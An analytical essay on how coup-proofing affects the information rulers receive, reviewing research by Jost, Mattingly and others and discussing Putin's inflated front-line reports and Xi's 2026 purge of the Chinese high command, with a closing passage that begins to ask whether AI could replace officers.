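Researchers have mostly studied how coup-proofing affects battlefield results. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, expected it to damage soldiers' leadership, their initiative, and their ability to coordinate different units. For each pair of attacking and defending states, they calculated how many of the attacker's soldiers died for each of the defender's. They compared this ratio with the attacker's coup-proofing relative to the defender's, since an army that avoids large exercises may suffer little if its enemy avoids them too. The more an attacker coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy soldier it killed.

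Of the three weaknesses that Pilster and Böhmelt expected, only poor coordination has much to do with information, and that information passes between units rather than up to the ruler. An attacking army could lose two men for every defender lost while its ruler received exact figures each evening. The study's casualty figures may also be unreliable if they come from the armies involved. But an army that hid its own dead and exaggerated the enemy's would look more effective than it was, so such lying would tend to conceal the effect that Pilster and Böhmelt found.

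Narang and Talmadge studied which states won wars. For their Wartime Civil-military Relations Data Set, they looked beyond coups for subtler signs of how each state and its army dealt with each other. States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a significant role at home, were substantially less likely to win wars against other states. Narang and Talmadge found the same after controlling for regime type and material strength.

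Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that took a significant part in domestic administration lost wars at nearly three times the rate of those that did not, and that every army that discriminated on ethnic, ideological or similar grounds lost within six months. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the case of Iraq, which chose many of its officers for family and party ties, fought Iran for eight years, and did not lose. Either the category of discriminating armies is narrower than it sounds, or the summary is too sweeping.

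Narang and Talmadge's results support the claim that coup-proofed states lose more often. They are also compatible with the claim that these states' rulers are misinformed, but they can't separate bad information from other causes of defeat, such as poor training, old equipment or a stronger enemy. An army that runs provinces, for example, has less time to train for war and may lose even if its officers report honestly.

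Some statistical evidence suggests that these rulers know their armies are weak. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown and colleagues (2015) argue that leaders who have coup-proofed their forces compensate when they face external threats by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or by forming alliances. Sudduth reports that global data for 1970 to 2001 support this. A leader who believed his army was excellent would have less reason to seek these substitutes. But a leader who seeks them may know only that his army is weaker than it could be, since he gave the orders that weakened it. Saddam wanted the option of using chemical weapons against Iran, yet he still misjudged his ground forces in 2003.

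### Jost's data on how leaders receive advice

Jost comes closer to measuring information, because his data describe the rules by which it reaches a leader. In *Bureaucracies at War* he calls these rules national security institutions. They govern how diplomats, defence officials and intelligence services deal with the leader and with one another. Jost focuses on how easily a leader can get information from officials and whether agencies can see and challenge one another's reports.

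| Institution | How the rules work | How the leader is likely to go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Officials sit on the bodies that advise the leader, and agencies share information | Least likely to miscalculate | India after it created its National Security Council in the late 1990s |
| Siloed | Agencies report to the leader but cannot check one another | He acts on reports that no other agency has tested | Pakistan in the 1990s |
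| Fragmented | The leader decides largely without the agencies | He acts without facts that his own officials have | The Soviet Union during much of Khrushchev's rule |

He also has a fourth type, which he calls dictatorial, but it rarely occurs and he gives it little attention.

An integrated system gives officials a motive to look for information, because what they find can affect a decision. When they also see what other agencies know, they can tell which of their own facts matter, and each agency risks exposure if it slants a report. In a siloed system, the leader may receive many reports, but nobody can contradict them. The guard and the regular battalion on neighbouring ridges would fit the siloed type, as would Saddam's security organisations after his 1996 order.

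Fragmented systems do damage more slowly, because officials whose work cannot influence the leader stop developing expertise and have less to tell him if he ever asks. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says these officials instead try to find out what the leader thinks and look for evidence that he is right. If they can do neither, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens. An able official may therefore become a poor adviser even if he was not promoted for loyalty.

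Leaders accept these losses because well-informed officials are dangerous. An official who knows the facts can oppose the leader in front of other politicians or the public, and in some countries can help remove him by force. In Jost's theory, leaders choose integrated institutions only when they think well-informed officials do not threaten them. A leader who fears his officials but also faces serious foreign enemies has to balance that fear against his need for what they know, so Jost thinks he is more likely to choose silos, which bring him reports while keeping the agencies apart. If his main worries are domestic, he has less use for the officials and may cut them out.

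Jost's theory and results cover the effects of several kinds of distrust, and fear of the army is only one of them. President Lyndon Johnson, for example, had no reason to expect a coup. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of Jost's book, summarises his finding that Johnson pushed the National Security Council aside in favour of informal Tuesday lunches, partly because he feared dissent from officials. Repeated war games had predicted that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

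#### The cross-national results

Jost's data set covers these institutions in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. An earlier version ended in 2012 and included 857 bodies, according to a notice from Harvard's Belfer Center. Jost compared the institutions with the results of international crises. By his count, states failed to achieve their goals in over half of the crises they started after the Second World War. Leaders with integrated institutions succeeded more often, and according to Mastro, institutional design predicted performance in a crisis better than regime type did. An autocrat who includes his officials in decisions may therefore do better than an elected leader who does not.

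Jost infers miscalculation from results, without having observed leaders' beliefs in the 152 countries he studied. He acknowledges this problem in the ChinaTalk interview, where he points out that a leader can win a bet that had a 5% chance of success, and that only a pattern over time shows whether the leader bets badly. Suppose well-informed leaders fail in 45% of the crises they start and badly informed leaders fail in 60%. If a historian thinks a leader is equally likely to be well or badly informed, one failure should raise the estimated probability that the leader was badly informed from 50% to only 57%. Jost's large sample is therefore an advantage over an argument built on a single disaster.

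His sample also includes only crises that leaders chose to start, so it omits the ones they wrongly avoided. An overcautious ruler could look successful in such data.

Integrated institutions could also improve results without making the leader's beliefs more accurate. The Belfer Center notice describes an earlier version of the argument, in which weak or exclusionary institutions lead states to miss intelligence and send contradictory messages abroad. If the foreign ministry offers talks while the army moves troops, a crisis may end badly even though the leader judged his enemy correctly. The cross-national correlation does not show how much of the difference comes from better advice and how much from better coordination.

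#### Mao in 1962 and 1969

The case studies help here because they follow particular pieces of information. In the spring of 1962 Mao learned from intelligence that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was preparing to attack the mainland. The foreign ministry and the army discussed what to do in fairly candid meetings. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, so they asked the Americans through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. President Kennedy personally approved the reply. Jost found the Chinese cable relaying it and a distribution list that included Mao, senior members of the Politburo, the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and the Central Military Commission. Mao mobilised troops openly but did not use force.

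By 1969 Mao had turned on the officials who had served him in that crisis, and the Cultural Revolution had broken up the bodies through which they advised him. In March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border, because Mao expected a show of strength to make Moscow back down. Soviet forces instead escalated and opened another front in the west by August, and by autumn Moscow was making veiled nuclear threats. The Soviet records that Jost has seen contain no sign that, before the ambush, Moscow was about to attack.

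Comparing Mao at different times removes differences in personality and country, but not differences in circumstances. In 1962 China was recovering from a famine, which gave Mao a reason for caution whatever his diplomats said. He also broke up the bureaucracy largely because he thought it would abandon the revolution after his death, so the case is stronger evidence about distrust of officials than about fear of a coup. The Warsaw cable is still better evidence on information than any of the battlefield statistics, because it shows a specific fact reaching a ruler. The Chinese negotiator wrote in his memoirs that the cable had a large influence on Mao.

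China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam helps distinguish the quality of a ruler's information from his army's fighting power. Deng Xiaoping expected a short, punitive war to change Vietnamese policy, as he believed the 1962 war had changed India's. The Chinese army eventually took its military objectives, but Vietnam did not change course. According to Mastro, Jost blames this misjudgment on a system in which agencies did not examine one another's assumptions. Statistics on victories and casualties could easily miss this kind of mistake, because the army achieved its objectives.

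Pakistan is the case closest to coup-proofing. Mastro reports Jost's finding that its leaders favoured silos because of the persistent threat of a coup. During the 1990s a cabinet committee gave diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers regular access to the prime minister, but they had few ways to share information with each other beforehand. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved the advance into Kashmir without an effective way to test the army's advice. The silos had limited the information he received, and they did not prevent the army from overthrowing him that October.

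#### Mastro's objections

Mastro finds the argument convincing overall but thinks it makes officials look too well informed. Jost's cases suggest that leaders could have avoided miscalculation by using what their officials already knew. But the officials also had incomplete information and disagreed about what it meant, and war may involve too many variables for any bureaucracy to predict. Jost can answer part of this objection. If officials knew no more than their leaders, consulting them should have made no difference, but his data show one. This answer works only if the institutions caused the difference.

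She also points out that leaders fit accurate information to what they already believe, and that they tend to rely on personal impressions, whereas intelligence services rely on military capabilities. Stalin's dismissal of the warning of 17 June 1941 is an obvious example. It is also unclear how much information is enough in a crisis, or which kind of bureaucracy can assemble it fastest. An integrated system could produce a balanced assessment but deliver it too late.

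Jost accepts in theory the argument that a sensible leader would discount biased advice, but he thinks that people enjoy good news about themselves and do not discount it enough. His data on institutions do not test this psychological claim.

### Who becomes a general in China

Jost's theory concerns what officials can tell a leader. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) studies an earlier stage, which is how officers rise high enough to inform him. He collected data on the careers of 1,231 senior officers of the PLA, China's armed forces, covering more than 10,000 appointments. Most of his analysis covers 674 officers between 1978 and 2019.

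Mattingly counts an officer as loyal if the officer's career overlapped with that of a paramount leader, usually because they served in the same military region at the same time. Wang Jiaocheng, for example, was deputy chief of staff of the Nanjing region when Xi Jinping governed Fujian, a province within it. As head of the Central Military Commission, Xi later gave Wang command of another region. Mattingly measures competence by whether an officer had graduated from a university or military academy and whether the officer had fought in a war after 1949. The party also sees how officers perform in exercises, but outsiders do not.

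These traits all made an officer more likely to become a full member of the Central Committee, the party body of about 200 people that helps choose the top leaders.

| Trait | Membership without it | Membership with it | Difference after adjusting for other traits and decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to a paramount leader | 21% | 41% | 15 points |
| College or academy training | 16% | 29% | 9 points |
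| Combat experience after 1949 | 19% | 50% | 24 points |

Mattingly concludes that loyalty to individual leaders matters most, but combat experience made a larger difference in these figures. The traits he measured and the decade together explain only about 17% of the variation in who reached the committee.

The mix of generals on the Central Committee changed with the threats that leaders faced. Mattingly treats the party congresses of 1987 and 2012 as times of domestic threat. The first coincided with student protests and a split in the leadership, and the second with an open bid for power by the politician Bo Xilai. Around these congresses, 39% of the generals on the committee had a tie to a paramount leader, compared with 21% at other times. After the Taiwan crisis of 1995 raised the danger of war with the United States, 23% of the generals had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% in periods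 without such a threat.

This is a small number of events on which to base a general rule. Xi also took over at the 2012 congress, and a new leader may promote his friends whether or not he feels threatened. Timing could explain part of the result for combat experience. An officer who was 35 during the invasion of Vietnam was 53 in 1997, a likely age for high command. Ten years earlier, many veterans of that war were too junior, and later they began to retire.

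Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, thought China had little reason to adopt practices meant to prevent coups. Mattingly disagrees, and his figures suggest that personal ties matter even in an established one-party state. They do not show that Xi's generals are bad at their jobs, because Mattingly did not measure how well officers commanded, and an officer with personal ties can also have a degree and a combat record.

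Mattingly also did not measure candour, and such ties could increase or reduce it. A general who owes his career to Xi may be reluctant to disappoint him. But a leader who has worked with an officer knows things about the officer's ability that he could not learn from a file, and the officer may feel safe enough to be frank. In Iraq, the commander who telephoned his neighbours during the war could do so because he came from Saddam's home region. Mattingly's data also end in 2019, before the purges of senior officers that began in 2023.

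### What else could explain the results

Sudduth reports broad agreement that rulers adopt coup-proofing when they think the risk of a coup is high, and the conditions that create this risk may also make an army fight badly. Suppose there are 100 poor states, which lose 60% of their wars, and 100 rich states, which lose 30%, and that coup-proofing has no effect on these rates. If 80 of the poor states and 20 of the rich ones coup-proof, the coup-proofed states will lose 54% of their wars and the others 36%. A researcher who ignored wealth would conclude that coup-proofing made defeat 50% more likely.

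Narang and Talmadge's adjustment for material strength reduces this problem. But rich democracies tend to have educated recruits, well-maintained equipment and few quarrels between politicians and generals, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Jost's results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Mastro notes that allies of the United States are more likely to have integrated institutions. They may also do better in crises because the United States supports them.

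Defeat can also lead to coup-proofing, because a lost battle discredits a ruler and angers his officers, and he may respond by splitting the army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) raises a related problem, which is that an army may retaliate against a dictator who tries to divide it. If rulers therefore wait until the army is too weak to resist, coup-proofing cannot have caused that weakness.

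Long wars may instead reduce coup-proofing. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states, which they attribute to the obstacles such wars create for plotters. A ruler who survives the first years may be able to relax his controls, as Saddam did after 1986. A state that loses in a few weeks has no time to do so. If researchers score each army near the end of its war, they will find more coup-proofing among quick losers than among armies that fought long wars, even if both groups began with the same practices. Researchers can avoid this bias by scoring armies before the first battle.

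Coup-proofed rulers may also lose more wars because they knowingly accept worse odds. Sudduth describes research suggesting that these rulers face few domestic consequences after a military defeat, since their officers are in no position to punish them. The ruler in the earlier example gains 10 from a victory and loses 10 from a defeat, so he attacks only if his chance of winning is above 50%. If coup-proofing cuts his loss from defeat to 4, he will attack whenever that chance is above 29%. He will then start and lose more wars even with perfectly accurate information. His record would look like a misinformed ruler's, both in statistics on defeat and in Jost's statistics on failed crises.

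Because of confounding, coup-proofing may weaken armies less than the statistics suggest. The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that it has to weaken them at all. According to Mattingly's summary of Reiter's article *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020), some leaders use methods of control that do not lower the quality of their officers. Mattingly partly agrees, because Chinese leaders usually try to promote officers who are both loyal and professional, but he thinks they find this hard to sustain under an acute threat. North Vietnam also used political officers to control its army, with little harm to its fighting power.

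Reiter's objection weakens any index that adds different coup-proofing measures together, because pay, political officers and a rival guard may have different effects. It is less reassuring about the information a ruler receives, since he could appoint able generals, equip them well and let them train, but still forbid them to talk to one another. His army might fight well as long as its plans worked, while he received several competent accounts of the war that nobody had compared.

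## Russia and China seen from outside

Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping are both still in power, and their generals' reports to them are secret. Outsiders can see whom the two men dismiss, which posts stay empty, what official newspapers print and what leaks, but the only briefings they see are the few that the Kremlin films for television. They have to infer what Putin or Xi hears from his public statements and decisions. Either can mislead, because a ruler may lie about a war he understands well or ignore an accurate report.

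Because Russia is at war, outsiders can compare its official claims with video from the front, often within days. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, so nobody can check its officers' reports against battles. But Xi has removed so many senior officers that outsiders can use the purge as evidence about the Chinese military.

### Before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Accurate warnings were available to Putin before he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Russian leaders of the consequences. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the Russian general staff, predicted in a Moscow military weekly that Ukrainians would resist and Russia would not win quickly. It is unknown whether anyone who reported to Putin told him the same.

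On 21 February state television showed Putin asking the members of his Security Council, one by one, whether to recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine. The head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stammered, and Putin told him to speak plainly. The scene suggests how uncomfortable it was to hesitate in front of Putin, but it doesn't show what Naryshkin's service had told Putin in private about Ukraine's army.

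The makeup of the invasion force is better evidence of what the planners believed. They sent riot police from the National Guard into Ukraine alongside the army's leading troops, which makes sense only if they expected to control crowds more than to fight for cities. Many commanders learned only days or hours beforehand that they were going to war. This secrecy hid the plan from Ukraine and from officers who could have pointed out its faults. But any government planning a surprise attack limits who knows about it, so the secrecy alone does not prove that Putin feared his officers.

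Putin's own beliefs could have produced the same mistake. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and that belief could have led him to expect that Ukrainians would barely fight, even without a frightened adviser telling him so. Egorov and Sonin's theory of degenerate autocracy would explain why he had poor advisers, but it can't show that their advice mattered more than his beliefs.

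In March 2022 American officials said that Putin felt misled by his military and that his advisers were afraid to tell him the truth. They cited declassified intelligence but published no documents, and they had an interest in setting Putin against his generals. CIA analysts have long questioned whether his advisers are honest with him about the war, according to The Irish Times' *CIA director gives bleak assessment of Russia’s war in Ukraine* (2026). The analysts' doubts are somewhat credible because American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence for them.

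### "Beautiful reports" from the front

The evidence is better later in the war because Russian leaders had begun to make specific claims about territory. In late August 2025 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, announced the capture of thousands of square kilometres and nearly 150 settlements. The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Inflates Battlefield Gains After a Costly Summer Offensive* (2025) that Western analysts, Ukrainian officials and even pro-Russian military bloggers thought the gains were much smaller. The bloggers call false accounts of success "beautiful reports".

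Outsiders test claims of captured territory mainly by working out where soldiers filmed their videos. In the summer of 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Bilyi Kolodiaz, a large settlement in the Kharkiv region. The independent news site Meduza pointed out in *Putin announced battlefield encirclements that the evidence doesn’t show* (2026) that Russian units then published videos of strikes on Ukrainian positions inside the settlement. The method has gaps. The newest videos from the area dated from mid-August, so in early September Meduza could not rule out that the situation had changed since then.

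Several analysts have compared Putin's statements with this kind of evidence. The analysis site Re: Russia reviewed his claims since the autumn of 2025 in *Disconnected From Reality*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, checked his figures for August 2026 in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 2, 2026* (2026). Kirichenko (2026) describes the dispute over the small city of Sviatohirsk in *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?*

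| Putin's claim | Other evidence | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025: Kupyansk is completely in Russian hands | In June 2026 Putin himself said his troops were still 2.5 to 4 km from its western edge | Re: Russia |
| December 2025: Russia controls half of Lyman | In late June 2026 some Ukrainian trackers still showed no Russian troops in the city | Re: Russia |
| September 2026: Russia took 270 square km of the Donetsk region in August | Russian forces seized about 73 square km | Institute for the Study of War |
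| September 2026: Russia has taken Sviatohirsk | Days later Ukraine released film from inside the city, which it still held | Kirichenko |

On 16 October 2026 the Kremlin released film of Putin at a command post with Gerasimov. Reading from papers, Putin said that Russia had taken 6,500 square kilometres since January. That was five times what the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState showed, according to The Daily Beast's *Putin Brutally Mocked by His Own for Bogus War Briefing*. The Institute for the Study of War put Russia's net gain from January to September even lower, at about 144.5 square kilometres, or one forty-fifth of Putin's figure, according to *GENERALI LAGALI PUTINA, A ON SADA OBMANJUJE AMERIKANCE!* in the Serbian news outlet Kurir. A net figure subtracts the ground that Ukraine retook, which may explain part of the difference. Putin's figure was therefore exaggerated, though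 it is uncertain by how much.

At the same briefing Gerasimov announced the capture of Kupyansk, nearly a year after he had first announced it.

The blogger Yuri Kotenok says that commanders report a limited assault or a reconnaissance patrol as the capture of a village, and that the high command encourages this because exaggeration helps an officer's career. The distortion reportedly grows as reports pass up the ranks. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, blames the false reports on Putin's unrealistic objectives. He told Kirichenko that commanders at all levels receive goals and deadlines they cannot meet, and lie to avoid losing their posts. Lee also says that Russian commanders have maps that place their troops 10 to 15 kilometres too far forward.

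These lies also get soldiers killed. A commander who has reported the capture of a village may send more men to take it before anyone notices, or send a few to hold up a flag for a photograph. Lee says that Ukraine has inflicted heavy losses on the units that do this. Once officers know that headquarters wants a photograph of a flag, they can produce one without taking the village, which makes the photograph a weaker check on false reports. Video is also becoming less useful as evidence. Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated or AI-altered footage to claim ground that Russia has not taken, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). Much of this seems to be a grassroots effort aimed at the public, so it doesn't prove that the footage has deceived Putin.

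### Does Putin believe the reports?

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 6, 2026* (2026) concludes that the Russian military systematically misinforms Putin about the front. Other analysts think he knows at least part of the truth. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, argues that he aims his optimistic claims mainly at Western leaders, to convince them that supporting Ukraine is futile. Re: Russia considers his account of the front deliberate manipulation because he repeated claims about the same cities six or seven months later, apparently assuming his audience had forgotten them.

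Comparing Putin's claims with events partly supports the sceptics. Russian forces took less than 100 square kilometres in May and June 2026, compared with about 1,000 in the same months of 2025. The offensive sped up again in late summer, which is why Meduza thought Putin's optimism was not baseless. The Institute estimates that from September onward Russia lost more ground than it gained. Putin described a steady advance throughout. If he were repeating reports that exaggerated every gain by the same factor, his account should have become gloomier in the spring. Either the reports he receives barely change with events, or his statements are scripted regardless of what he is told.

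The claim about Sviatohirsk is harder to explain as scripted. If Putin knew that Ukraine still held the city, he had good reason to choose a claim that Ukrainian soldiers could not disprove on video, and this one embarrassed him in front of bloggers who support his war. Meduza reports that his claims that day surprised even people behind Telegram channels close to the command, who probably work at the headquarters responsible for those sectors. If they do, some of the falsehoods may have entered the chain of command above them, which complicates the usual account of lies growing from rank to rank.

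When he made the claim, Putin said he receives information from practically all command bodies, the security services and other agencies, and therefore has "a fairly objective picture", according to TASS's *Putin reports Russian advances on several fronts*. Several sources would help if they were independent. But if the security services copy the army's maps, any mistake in them reaches Putin more than once, and he may take the repetition as confirmation.

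A few days earlier, the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had visited Moscow and given the head of Russia's FSB security service a bleak assessment of Russia's war. Some American officials hoped that Putin, a former intelligence officer, would take it more seriously than an ordinary diplomatic message. Outsiders don't know whether the FSB passed it on unchanged. Even if it did, Putin could dismiss it as pressure from a government that wanted him to make a deal, much as Stalin dismissed Churchill's warning.

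At a televised ceremony in June 2026, seven of the nine assault troops who spoke told Putin to his face that they lacked equipment for drone warfare, such as satellite communications, heavy drones and electronic jammers. Putin and his defence minister, Andrei Belousov, replied that the technology existed and only needed to be mass-produced. Putin said that Russia had a satellite system no worse than the American network Starlink. Russia had launched 16 production satellites by then, while Starlink had thousands. When one soldier asked for permission to buy detectors for a Ukrainian drone outside the official system, Putin refused because choosing equipment was the ministry's job.

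These soldiers spoke to the president directly, so the reporting chain cannot explain why he rejected what they told him. Belousov may have misled him about the satellites beforehand. But Putin also had a political reason to defend his centralised procurement system, and the soldiers' complaints implied that it was failing. Complaining about jammers is also safer than telling the president that Ukraine still holds a city he has claimed.

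### How much of this comes from fear of a coup?

Putin has taken measures against coups, including creating the National Guard in 2016 and putting a former bodyguard in command of it. In June 2023 the Wagner private army, which had fought beside the regular forces, marched towards Moscow. A few weeks later General Ivan Popov lost command of an army in southern Ukraine. He said in a recorded message that he had complained to his superiors about heavy losses and the lack of means to counter Ukrainian artillery. A court later jailed him for fraud. His dismissal fits a regime that had just become more afraid of outspoken officers, but his superiors may have disliked criticism anyway, and the fraud may have been real.

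Most of the false reports can be explained without coup-proofing. Commanders who claim villages they have not taken are hiding their failures so that they can keep their posts or win promotion, as careerists do in any army. Iraqi officers had reason to conceal enemy positions from neighbouring units for fear of seeming to conspire, but no public evidence shows that Russian officers do this. People who could never lead a coup are also punished for candour. The Atlantic Council reports that the economist Andrei Klepach lost his post at the national development bank after a speech was published in which he warned of a social crisis.

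Coup-proofing may matter more at the top of the military. Gerasimov has kept his post despite making claims that Ukraine and Russia's own bloggers have publicly refuted. Putin may value his loyalty above his accuracy, but he may equally want to use the claims in negotiations. In Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Russian negotiators said that their forces had taken half of the remaining Ukrainian-held land in the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia most wants. Lee is probably right that Putin thinks the situation at the front is better than it is, but there is only weak evidence that fear of a coup is the reason.

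### The purge of the Chinese high command

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of two members of the Central Military Commission: Zhang Youxia, its senior vice chairman and the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. China formally has two Central Military Commissions, one of the party and one of the state, normally with the same members. In August the two generals lost their seats on the state commission, according to Easy Mandarin News' *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli Expelled from the Party and the Military* (2026). On 21 September the party's leaders expelled them from the party. The commission had already decided to expel them from the armed forces.

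Late in October the Central Committee confirmed these expulsions and those of 31 other officials. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the commission's remaining vice chairman, to the Politburo. He and Xi are now the commission's only active members, according to Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials*. Zhang Shengmin is a political commissar who made his career in discipline and personnel, and he oversaw the investigations of his former colleagues. Other officers presumably still brief Xi on operations, but the only general still active on the commission has no operational background.

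*Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public count of the purge. Its database covers the Central Military Commission and the two grades below it from 2022 to early 2026. The authorities had officially expelled or dismissed at least 36 of these senior officers. Including others who had gone missing, the total was as high as 101.

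Almost two-thirds of the larger figure therefore depends on absences. A Chinese general who disappears from public view is often under investigation, but he may also be ill, retired or in an unannounced new post. The political scientist Taylor Fravel used the larger figure to estimate the purge's effect on the PLA's leadership, which he puts at about 176 posts. He counted each post once, even if two of its holders had fallen, and found that the purge had affected about 52% of the posts. At the deputy level, about two-thirds of the affected officers came from the command track, which means that many would lead troops in a war.

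Official accounts of the purge give reasons but no proof. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) states that the two generals formed cliques, took huge bribes for promotions, and were "disloyal and dishonest to the Party". The last charge is a stock phrase in party disciplinary notices, so it does not show that the generals sent false reports. Easy Mandarin News notes that officials have not disclosed the sums or the evidence. The army's newspaper wrote that the case had removed a major political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

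Thomas Christensen, writing in the CSIS collection, considers the corruption charge a distraction, because everyone near the top of the PLA has paid, taken or tolerated bribes and so corruption cannot explain why Xi chose these men. He gives more weight to the charge that Zhang disregarded Xi's authority as chairman. John Culver, another contributor, relates the purge to 1989, when senior commanders at first resisted using force against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He thinks Xi wants an army that would not hesitate again. This is coup-proofing only in the wide sense, since the danger is an army that fails to defend the regime, and no public evidence shows that Zhang planned a coup.

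### Will Xi hear less bad news?

According to a widely reported American assessment, Xi has told the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Christensen fears that the generals were removed partly because they expressed realistic doubts about this goal. If he is right, their successors have a strong incentive to report only good news, and Xi could become too confident in a crisis. This remains uncertain because no outsider knows what Zhang told Xi.

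Joel Wuthnow, a PLA specialist at the US National Defense University, expects the disruption to pass, as the PLA emerged stronger from Xi's disruptive reorganisation of the command structure in 2015 and 2016. He expects the new generals to be better educated and have more technical knowledge than their predecessors, and thinks Xi may trust them more. He therefore sees the greater danger late in this decade and in the 2030s, when the PLA will have new leaders and more drones and missiles.

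Wuthnow shares Christensen's concern about candour, however. He worries that the new generals will be in a weaker position to object if Xi becomes as optimistic about a war as Putin was. They differ mainly about competence. If Wuthnow is right, Xi's future advisers will understand the PLA's weaknesses better than Zhang's generation did but will find it harder to argue with him. Zhang and Liu had both fought against Vietnam, while nobody now on the commission has combat experience. An officer with Zhang's experience and standing could question a plan with some authority, but a general whom Xi has just promoted over several ranks owes Xi his rank.

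China's exercises show some damage, and perhaps some recovery. Bonny Lin of CSIS notes that in 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them. In April 2025, after the commander responsible for Taiwan had disappeared, the PLA took 19 days to respond and held a smaller drill whose parts had little connection with one another. Xi appointed a new commander on 22 December, and a week later the PLA held a larger and better-planned exercise, though still 12 days after the event that prompted it. Both delays may have had political causes, and two exercises are a small sample. They suggest that filling a vacancy can restore planning quickly, as Wuthnow would expect, but they are not evidence of what the new commander tells Xi.

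The number of exercises along the border with India hardly changed even though six senior officers there lost their posts in 2024 and 2025. Suyash Desai, who compiled the figures, doubts that the number is a good measure of the exercises' quality. Frightened commanders may train harder to prove their loyalty, or they may prefer scripted drills in which nothing can go wrong. Scripted drills, like cancelled ones, give even honest officers nothing new to report.

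Late in 2025 China brought in rules against fabricated training results, which suggests that Xi's staff already distrusted some of the reports they received. Enforcing them may be difficult because honest figures look like a decline after a year of exaggerated ones, as in Putkaradze's model. The rules would probably work better if officers could correct old figures without punishment, but the purge gives them little reason to expect that.

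### Could removing corrupt officers improve reports?

Beijing's account deserves consideration because corruption does produce false reports. An officer who has sold fuel must falsify his fuel records, and one who bought his promotion may not understand what his units tell him. Xinhua's charges against Zhang and Liu concern this trade in promotions. If the charges are true, removing such men could make reports more accurate even if officers remain just as afraid to report bad news.

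But a purge also frightens honest officers. Suppose that 30 of 100 unit commanders steal and falsify their reports to hide it, and that 10% of the other 70 conceal a failure out of fear. Xi receives 37 false reports. If a purge cuts the number of thieves to 10 but 30% of the other 90 commanders now conceal a failure out of fear, he still receives 37. Those reports would also be harder to detect, because an inspector can measure the fuel in a tank but not a commander's private doubts about landing on Taiwan.

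The widespread corruption that Christensen describes makes this worse. If almost every general has taken or tolerated bribes, Xi can bring a true charge against almost any of them at any time. An officer who thinks investigators pursue whoever displeases Xi will protect himself by pleasing Xi rather than by avoiding corruption.

Evidence from the trials could help distinguish between these explanations. Verdicts that describe weapons that did not work or inspections that never happened would support Beijing's explanation, especially if outsiders could confirm the details. A verdict that gives only a sum of money would not, since investigators could probably find such a sum for most generals.

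Xi's next promotions will also be informative. Brian Hart of CSIS thinks Xi may choose either forceful commanders who can expose problems in their organisations or, out of fear of rival power bases, loyal implementers who avoid drawing attention. The second choice would support Christensen's fear. The evidence would be stronger if an officer lost his post after asking for more time to prepare his forces.

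Wuthnow thinks Xi may postpone the 2027 goals by a few years. A postponement would suggest that someone had given him an unwelcome assessment, though he could also see the need for delay from the number of vacancies. If he keeps the date, outsiders will not know whether the PLA is ready or its generals are afraid to say it isn't.

The PLA's criticism of its own failings is easier to follow. Chinese leaders have for years complained in public of a "peace disease" and of officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. If such complaints disappeared while inexperienced officers still held many commands, self-censorship would be a likelier explanation than improvement. Christensen's prediction could come true within months, since the new generals have already seen what happened to their predecessors. Wuthnow's prediction concerns officers who will need years to gain experience,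 so a run of poor exercises in 2027 would not prove him wrong.

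## Whether replacing officers with AI would remove the threat of a coup

Xi can dismiss any general he distrusts, but he must then appoint a successor who has seen what happened to the last one. A ruler who could give the general's work to an AI system might escape this cycle. No known regime has replaced its officers with AI systems, so the evidence consists of arguments about what such systems could do and analogies with human armies.

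### Advice, staff work and armed machines

The effect of AI on the risk of a coup depends greatly on whether an army uses it to advise officers, to do staff work, or to command armed machines. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the rapid development and deployment of AI in weapons and command systems. Many drones can already engage targets automatically, according to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). But automatic targeting does not replace an officer who still decides when and where to send the drone.

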